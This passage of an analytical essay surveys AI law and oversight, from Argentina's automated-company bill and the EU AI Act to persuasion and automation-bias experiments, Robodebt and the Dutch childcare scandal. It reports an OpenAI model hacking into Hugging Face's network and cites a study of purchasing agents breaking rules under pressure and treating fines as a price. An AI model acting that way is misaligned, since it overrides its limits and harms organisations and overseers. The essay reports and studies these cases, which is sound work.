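Milei published a long reply on 18 June, which ABC Color's *Milei entra en una disputa con Harari* (2026) summarises. He argues that people exploit loopholes too, and nobody abolishes companies for that reason. AI-run companies, he says, would face the same penalties as any other. If they are riskier than human-run ones, he thinks the case for personhood becomes stronger, because a recognised company is easier to regulate. He also expects AI to produce many small companies instead of a few dominant ones, so personhood would counter concentrated power.

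Milei's best point is about regulation. An AI agent that trades through somebody's personal account doesn't appear in any register, whereas a company called "Automatizada" has a name, accounts and an address where a victim can send a claim. But a government could require every trading agent to be registered and still make its owner pay for all the damage it causes. Milei's argument therefore supports registration, but not the bill's limit on what victims can recover.

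His answer on penalties is weaker. If the law applies the same penalties to a company with no people in it, only the financial ones have any effect, and those are limited to the company's assets. The number of companies is also a poor measure of concentration when one person can set up 10,000 of them and run copies of the same model in each.

One weakness of Harari's argument is its assumption that an AI executive would try to keep its company in business. A system with copies elsewhere might have no reason to prevent one company's failure, and then the threat of bankruptcy wouldn't deter it. Either way, the law couldn't rely on that threat to produce good behaviour. Harari also described companies with no human involvement or responsibility, which fits Article 14 fairly well but not the DAO form.

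### The August change, and the bill's status

On 20 August 2026 Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the government's senators, announced that the automated companies would need someone accountable after all. Allied senators had been unwilling to support the bill without this requirement. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that the new wording would require identifiable human beings, and that Sturzenegger agreed to it and helped draft it.

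Bullrich's words were less clear. She spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also said the managing body should include at least one *persona jurídica*, a legal person such as a company, with the competence to control automated systems. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* describes the change as requiring a natural or a legal person. If a company is enough, an automated company could name another, equally empty company as its responsible party. Requiring a human being would give the victim someone to sue, though without insurance, one person's savings won't cover a $50 million loss.

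Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that in September more than thirty civil society organisations asked the Senate to go further by deleting both company forms and holding a public hearing. They also asked for a rule that a human must authorise, in advance and on the record, any significant company action taken through AI. The main industrial employers' association also wanted both forms withdrawn, so the opposition included business as well as civil society groups. In their letter, the civil society organisations noted that the government had rejected all seventeen minimum conditions put to the committee in June, and that Sturzenegger himself had called the scheme an "experiment".

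It should be possible to stop an experiment. Argentina could license fifty such companies for three years, require them to carry insurance, and let the law lapse unless Congress renewed it.

In October 2026 the bill was not yet in force. It had been stuck in the Senate for four months without a date for debate, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). The companies registry had meanwhile introduced other parts of the reform by regulation, including wider company purposes and capital paid in cryptocurrency. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, would modernise company law while requiring identifiable human beings to be responsible. Argentina's delay has so far worked as Arrow and Fisher would hope, since legislators used the time to find the bill's main defect before it could hurt anybody.

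### Keeping a human in the decision

Other laws protect the people AI makes decisions about, without addressing the status of AI itself. The oldest major example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

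The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a credit agency can say that it only supplies a score and the bank can say that an employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The loan applicant therefore has a claim against the agency in such cases.

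The EU AI Act of 2024 adds bans and design rules. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Unlike most constitutional rights, these bans protect autonomy and privacy against companies as well as governments. But someone who objects to manipulation has to show both distorted behaviour and significant harm. A chatbot that gradually makes a million people slightly more dependent on it might never meet that test in any single case.

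Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess welfare claims. Developers must build them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing them must also know about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. For most uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Unlike Article 22, Article 14 applies even if no individual complains.

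The AI Act protects job applicants, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore gives almost no protection against a coup that relies on an obedient AI army.

California passed narrower rules in September 2026. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a law that bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, and another that requires them to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. If software flags a warehouse worker as slow because she was away for surgery, somebody must now look at her case before her employer can discipline or dismiss her. The disclosure law doesn't prevent layoffs, but it could produce evidence about how fast AI is replacing workers, which the debate on gradual disempowerment badly lacks.

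"Only" raises the same problem as "solely". If a manager spends ten seconds on each of 300 recommended dismissals, she finishes in 50 minutes, and on a lenient reading the employer hasn't relied only on AI. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers correct a machine's mistakes even when they have time. A legislature could at least require that reviewers have the power to reject a recommendation and that employers record how often they do. A court could then see if a reviewer had agreed with the software 300 times out of 300.

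### Public comments from real people

The Governor of California also lists a law that allows only humans, not bots, to comment publicly at local government meetings. This protects a small part of political liberty, since a few dozen residents can't compete with software that submits thousands of comments.

The rule is easy to apply to someone standing at a microphone, but much harder with a voice on a remote line. Asking for identification is the surest check, but California's open-meeting law has long barred councils from requiring people to register their names to attend. That protects tenants who want to criticise their landlord and workers who fear their employer. A personhood credential could keep speakers anonymous, but requiring one would exclude residents who don't have it.

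Using AI to tidy up a resident's own speech is also different from using it to invent a resident. A rule against AI editing would silence people who write badly or speak little English, so councils would do better to ask whether a comment comes from a real person than whether software helped with the wording.

### Can a company disown its chatbot?

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including fees and interest.

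In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and this one involved a plain false statement that Moffatt reasonably relied on. The result would be less certain if an agent had taken a harmful action that nobody at the company could have foreseen. But the case shows that a court can reject this defence under ordinary law, without a statute on AI personhood.

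A mother filed a wrongful-death suit in federal court in Florida against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked with one of the chatbots for months, had killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. It also argued that it offered a service, which would put it outside product-liability law.

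In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights later in the case. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) says she accepted neither of the company's arguments. That is right about the motion but makes the ruling sound more final than it was. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

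Bruce Schneier, a security expert, says that in such cases companies tend to call their systems' output protected speech when a state wants to regulate it, but blame the machine or the user when it harms someone. In 2026, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court in Colorado that its Grok model's output was protected speech. The year before, when Grok praised Hitler, the company had blamed a code update that was independent of the model. Google told a court in Munich that nobody should trust its AI summaries without checking them. Schneier argues that words no person chose are a product, and that the company that built the model should be responsible for them.

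He is right that companies shouldn't be able to have it both ways. But if the law treated AI output as nothing more than a product, the government could order chatbots not to criticise the president or explain how to get an abortion. Users would lose information they wanted, even though no human had written it. The First Amendment already protects people's right to receive ideas as well as to express them, so courts could strike down such an order to protect users without giving the chatbot any rights.

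Calling the output speech would not end a company's liability. Schneier himself mentions a young woman whom a Massachusetts court convicted of manslaughter in 2017 for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. Human speech can be fraud, defamation or incitement, and a court can apply those categories to a company whose product generates the words. Judge Conway's distinction between a dangerous design and an unwelcome idea is a reasonable start, though it will be hard to apply to a system trained to say whatever keeps the user talking.

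### A veto and two postponements

California's SB 1047 came closest to becoming a binding law against the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, and the state could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He argued that a rule based on size could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

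Colorado's AI Act concerned present harms. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing did not discriminate unlawfully, and to offer people an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on the improvements, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

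The EU's delay affects more people. The AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A European job applicant must therefore wait sixteen months longer for Article 14's protection, though the GDPR still covers her in the meantime.

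People read these three events as proof that legislators acted too soon, as victories for lobbyists, or as the ordinary correction of laws. Checking whether the complaint about the law was true, and what the legislature did after accepting the complaint, helps to distinguish these readings.

In the European case the complaint was largely true. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, and the bodies writing those standards were badly late. Legislators had set the date before they knew whether the standards would be ready, so the fault was in the timing, not the protections. Lobbying also mattered, as dozens of large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 and got most of it. But the amending law wasn't simply a retreat, because it also banned AI that creates intimate images of people without consent and AI-made child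 sexual abuse material.

The Commission had first suggested a trigger commitment, under which the duties would start once the standards were ready, with the later dates as a limit. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, probably rightly. Companies help write technical standards, so a company that wanted more time could have helped delay them.

Of the three, only SB 1047 is a test of acting against a threat that had not yet appeared. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so lobbying may partly explain Newsom's veto. But his complaint about the size threshold was serious, and the risk that such a rule will become obsolete is a standard objection to early regulation. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Both sides of the dispute over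 evidence-based policy support information-producing rules like these. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

That omission looks more serious since July 2026, when, according to Schneier, an OpenAI experiment went wrong and its AI model hacked into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face. This happened less than two years after the veto, and it was the type of unauthorised action by a very capable system that SB 1047's safety plans and shutdown duty were supposed to address. The bill might not have prevented it, because the attack may well have fallen below the damage threshold and a shutdown rule helps only if somebody notices in time.

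Colorado's law is the hardest case to describe as ordinary correction. The governor signed it while asking for it to be rewritten, which was an admission that it wasn't ready. But when nobody could agree on a rewrite, legislators changed only the date. The delay gave companies five more months before they had to pay for compliance, with nothing in return for the people the law was meant to protect.

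None of the three measures became permanent, which is one fear about acting early. One never began, and legislators postponed the other two before their main duties applied. By contrast, Congress repeatedly renewed the Patriot Act's surveillance powers. This is probably because rules on AI developers burden a few rich companies with lawyers and lobbyists, whereas surveillance places a small burden on each of millions of people, who don't know whether anyone is watching them. The permanent cost *m* in the worked example should therefore be smaller for duties on companies than for powers over citizens. The main risk with duties on companies is that they never take effect.

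### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026, a coalition with unusually varied politics tried to combine measures like these into a single programme, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The declaration aims to keep humans in charge, avoid concentrated power, protect human experience, preserve individual liberty and make AI companies legally accountable. It opposes legal personhood for AI and calls for off-switches on powerful systems. It would also prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

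The declaration did not cause most of the measures that resemble it. Idaho banned AI personhood four years before it. California's trade unions supported the state's workplace rules, and their federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, praised the rules on the day Newsom signed them. The declaration is, however, evidence that politicians of opposing parties can agree on such measures, which makes a law somewhat more likely to survive a change of government.

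The declaration's demands need very different amounts of evidence. A rule that every powerful system must have an off-switch places a fairly small burden on honest developers and remains useful even if the worst fears prove wrong. The prohibition on superintelligence reverses the burden of proof, as the strong precautionary principle does, so it is open to Sunstein's objection that forgoing a technology also harms people. It also works as a trigger in reverse, lifting a restriction when scientists agree. If a tenth of researchers still object after twenty years, some readers of the declaration will see a consensus and others a reason to keep the ban. A statute would have to name a body to decide what counts as agreement, and that body would hold a good deal of power over everyone else.

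## Controlled experiments on persuasion, oversight and public attention

Laws that require human review protect people only if the reviewers notice a machine's mistakes. A duty on AI agents to obey the law helps only if the agents still obey it when a manager tells them to break it. Researchers can test both conditions in experiments. They have also tested how well AI systems change people's minds, and whether warnings about human extinction make the public care less about the harms AI already causes.

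### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

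| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 13 |

The debaters were well placed to win. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically clear margin.

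In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Each person they talked to had a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Among both humans and AI systems, groups that made more claims were more persuasive.

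Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations either.

These experiments don't show that AI can win an election. The participants were volunteers paid to have the conversation, whereas a voter can leave it, and they rated policies rather than voting. The platform also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them down. A trusted friend, or a politician speaking in person, might be more persuasive than a stranger typing.

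### When persuasion threatens autonomy

People can be persuaded by an argument and keep their autonomy. A tenant who changes her mind after an AI system tells her some true facts about a rent law has used her own judgment on better information. Persuasion threatens autonomy when it bypasses that judgment, for example by lying, faking a friendship or hiding who is paying for the message.

The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade people with information. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had lied. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new one arrives about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Human debaters also overwhelm people with claims, but no human opponent could answer all of the AI's claims in time.

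A government could require political chatbots to write short, slow messages. In this experiment, that would have removed the AI's advantage in a single conversation, but it would also have given people less information. It also wouldn't stop a campaign from running a million slow conversations at once, which no team of debaters can do. Requiring campaigns to disclose who runs the chatbot and on whose behalf would restrict speech less. Disclosure alone may not weaken the persuasion much, though. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect.

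Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that supply these systems can decide which positions their models argue for. Even if every campaign could buy the same model, the supplier could make it more persuasive for one side. By Pettit's test, a supplier with that unchecked power would dominate the voters who rely on its models.

### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

An official who supervises an AI system can also be too easily convinced by it, even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people mostly couldn't provide the oversight these policies required, and that the policies made faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight worked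 before relying on it.

Green and Yiling Chen ran an experiment on this in 2019, in which people judged criminal defendants before trial with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. When they departed from the score, they made its predictions worse on average.

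A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest measure of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they described as a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
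|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The product was fake, and 12 errors in 40 is a lot for a medical tool, so the percentages may not apply in a real hospital. Rarer errors could do less damage overall but be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 500 correct answers has little reason to suspect the next one.

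Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI were asked to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for one group, and that group's diagnostic scores were significantly lower.

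The most encouraging result concerns default judgments, which let a debt collector win without a trial when the person being sued never responds. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks whether a claim meets the legal requirements and links each answer to the relevant passage in the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, compared with about 88 percent for the others, and took 26 percent less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

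Links to the evidence probably explain part of the difference from the radiologists. A student can open a cited page and see the date of a debtor's last payment, whereas a radiologist given only a category for a mammogram has nothing to look up. But the trial didn't include an assistant without links, so it can't show how much the links mattered. Also, only eleven of the reviews in each group involved a case that a court should have rejected outright. Students with the assistant let about two of those through, and the other students let three through.

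The same paper shows how poor human review can be without AI. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds on each. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. A law that moves such cases from a machine back to an overworked clerk may not give debtors a fairer hearing.

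### What a human-review law should require

Suppose a welfare system wrongly rejects 200 people. If reviewers did as well as the most experienced radiologists did against wrong advice, they would correct 91 of the rejections and leave 109 people without their benefits. If they did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists, they would correct only 40. Human review is worth having in both cases, but a government that calls it a full safeguard overstates what it does.

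Counting how often reviewers disagree with the machine would expose an official who approves everything, but it wouldn't show whether reviewers were right to disagree. *Man and machine* cites a study in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendation 70 percent of the time, and other research in which only some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were *less* likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. People can therefore intervene often and still miss the recommendations that most need correcting. Human review can still help. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed an AI system's suggested candidates reduced its gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

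A better test would be for an agency to slip 20 fictitious claims with wrong recommendations into its reviewers' work each month and record how many they catch. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch only five of the 20, the agency would have to give them more time, redesign the tool or stop using it. The law could also require reviewers to write down their own view of difficult cases before they see the machine's recommendation, though this would give up much of the time the machine saves.

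Planted mistakes would also help people prove that automation bias affected a decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this is hard to show in law, partly because people disagree about the right answer on matters such as fairness in hiring, and that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. A record of missed errors would give a rejected claimant more concrete evidence, at least where the error is factual.

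All of these methods need cases with a known answer. They can't show how well people would supervise an AI system whose reasoning no human can follow, which is the case Rost worries about.

### Do AI assistants support people's autonomy?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours that they think help people shape their own lives. For each behaviour, they sent every model 500 messages from simulated users. OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies out of ten, deducting points for specific faults, such as giving a student the full answer when she had asked only for guidance. The scores reported here are percentages, averaged over all the models.

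| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life choice | 39.2% |
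| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working out an answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models weren't consistently better at supporting autonomy. The newest ones in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62 and 81 percent on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10 percent. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent and their successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 12.7 percent. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use in October 2026. They suggest, however, that support for autonomy can get worse as models become more capable, and that somebody needs to keep measuring it.

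The scores also depend on a debatable view of autonomy. A tired user who explains why she wants an assistant to choose between two jobs for her has decided how to make the choice. An assistant that refuses may be protecting her independence or ignoring her wishes. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, they often disagreed with one another, and o3 agreed with their average more closely than individual people did. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as an objective measure or a target. Each test is a single exchange with an invented user, so it can't show whether months of using an assistant make a real person more or less able to run her own life.

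### AI agents under pressure to break the rules

The study that comes closest to testing how AI agents respond to illegal orders is *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026). It tested twelve models as chatbots that handle a company's purchasing, giving them rules to follow and then applying pressure. Demands from managers, financial incentives, pressure from employees and information about peers' outcomes all caused large compliance failures. Writing the rule into an agent's standing instructions was not enough by itself to make it comply. Neither the models' benchmark scores nor their developers' accounts of how they trained them predicted which models would break the rules.

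One surprising finding is that telling an agent the penalty for breaking a rule can make it *more* likely to break it, because it starts to treat the penalty as a price. If skipping a compulsory tender would save an agent's company $50,000 and the fine is $10,000, an agent that compares only those amounts will skip the tender. This casts doubt on the hope that AIs with property would behave well because courts could fine them. The evidence is indirect, since the chatbots had no money of their own to lose, but it suggests that a fine would have to exceed whatever the agent could gain.

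Agents can also break the law without any pressure. *EU-Agent-Bench* (October 2025) tests whether they violate EU law while carrying out ordinary, harmless requests, but it covers only single steps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (June 2026) introduces a test that follows groups of agents through a whole task in which finishing the job conflicts with the rules. It points out that an inspector who sees only the finished work will miss things the agents failed to do, such as encrypting a file or checking that someone had consented.

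A purchasing chatbot that bends a tender rule is very different from a military agent that helps with a coup. A model could be lax about procurement rules and still refuse to shoot protesters, or the reverse. Okamoto and colleagues also tested ordinary commercial-style assistants, not agents trained specifically to follow the law, so their results don't rule out law-following AI. But the results do show that a government can't infer from good scores on general tests that an agent will obey the law. The government would have to test each model in its intended role, with a superior who gives it illegal orders.

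### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from biased software and lost jobs, as critics of early action often say. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants were American, except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. Each group read five news items about either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, apart from a control group that read none. In the first experiment, participants rated what AI could do. The second introduced ratings of how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and the third used all three measures.

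Reading about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

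In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment found a change of +0.11, and its reported figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That seems to rule out a drop as large as the earlier one, but a small distraction effect remains possible. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

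Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, report that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, present harms may hold people's attention better than distant ones.

But surveys can't show what happens to policy attention. A participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, while a legislature has to divide limited time among them. The survey also measured reactions to one set of headlines, not to years of campaigning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

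The claim about policy is hard to test because so much happened at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT probably caused both the surge of investment in AI and the surge of warnings, so the warnings shouldn't be blamed for the investment. The same problem affects any count of parliamentary hearings. California's legislature passed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025 and workplace rules in 2026, which shows that one legislature can deal with both, but not whether the workplace rules would have come sooner without the debate about catastrophe. A better test would compare committees that heard many warnings about extinction with similar committees that heard few, and count the hearings, staff and money each then gave to present harms.

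## What deployed systems have done to people's rights

Deployed systems have already affected people outside experiments. The evidence comes from governments' automated welfare decisions, millions of people's conversations with AI assistants, and incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered other organisations' computers without permission. The welfare systems used the simplest software and did by far the most damage.

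### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual figures. The software divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that this averaging was inaccurate and did not follow the legal rules for calculating income.

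Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she owes nothing. But averaging spreads her $13,000 over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned $500 in each. The software then calculates that the government overpaid her by $150 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she gets a bill for $1,950. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out on the website Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

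The scheme denied people due process. Instead of proving a debt, the government asked people to explain the mismatch and billed those who couldn't, even if the payslips they needed were more than five years old. Before automation, staff had checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its height the scheme sent about that many letters a week. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives the total as $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each.

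Robodebt took more than four years to stop. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not comply with the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several oversight bodies then held inquiries and that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. But the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished and set no precedent, and the government didn't appeal them to a level where a ruling would have set one, so each win helped only the person who brought the case.

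The government abandoned debts based only on averaging in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared one of them invalid. Refunds began in 2020, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another $475 million. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commissioner remarks in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), on how little interest there seems to have been in whether the scheme was legal.

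Robodebt weakens the case for relying on human officials to refuse illegal orders. Many people worked on the scheme, and it went ahead even though some of them had read the legal advice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials got no explanation of why a score was high, so they had nothing to test it against. This makes automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, likely.

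The worst damage came from how officials read the law on repayment. A high score alone didn't cost anyone money, but a parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't show that she had paid €200 of her own share of the fees could owe the full amount. Officials also accused many parents of deliberate or gross negligence, often on thin evidence, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan. Some families lost their homes.

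The model was only part of the scandal, and accounts that blame an algorithm leave out most of what went wrong. Harsh recoveries began before 2013, and many victims came to the tax office's attention through investigations of whole childminding agencies that used no risk score.

Parents in the Netherlands lost due process and equal treatment. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Roughly 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and by 2025 officials had recognised about 40,000 as victims.

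The Netherlands was even slower than Australia to correct the harm. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of one group of families in 2017 and recommended compensation, but the highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Many families were still waiting for full compensation years later.

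An AI agent that reliably obeyed the law might have refused to issue Robodebt's bills, since income averaging was unlawful from the start. But it might have carried out many of the Dutch recoveries, because until 2019 the highest court said the law required them.

### A ruling on the design itself

Dutch ministry officials devised another system, SyRI, in 2014. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020), four local authorities used it to draw up lists of people they suspected of fraud. SyRI combined personal data from several public bodies, and the government kept the risk model secret. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued.

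In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI didn't comply with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that a state may link data to fight fraud, but they found this law too opaque because people couldn't check how the model worked or find out whether it had flagged them. The government didn't appeal.

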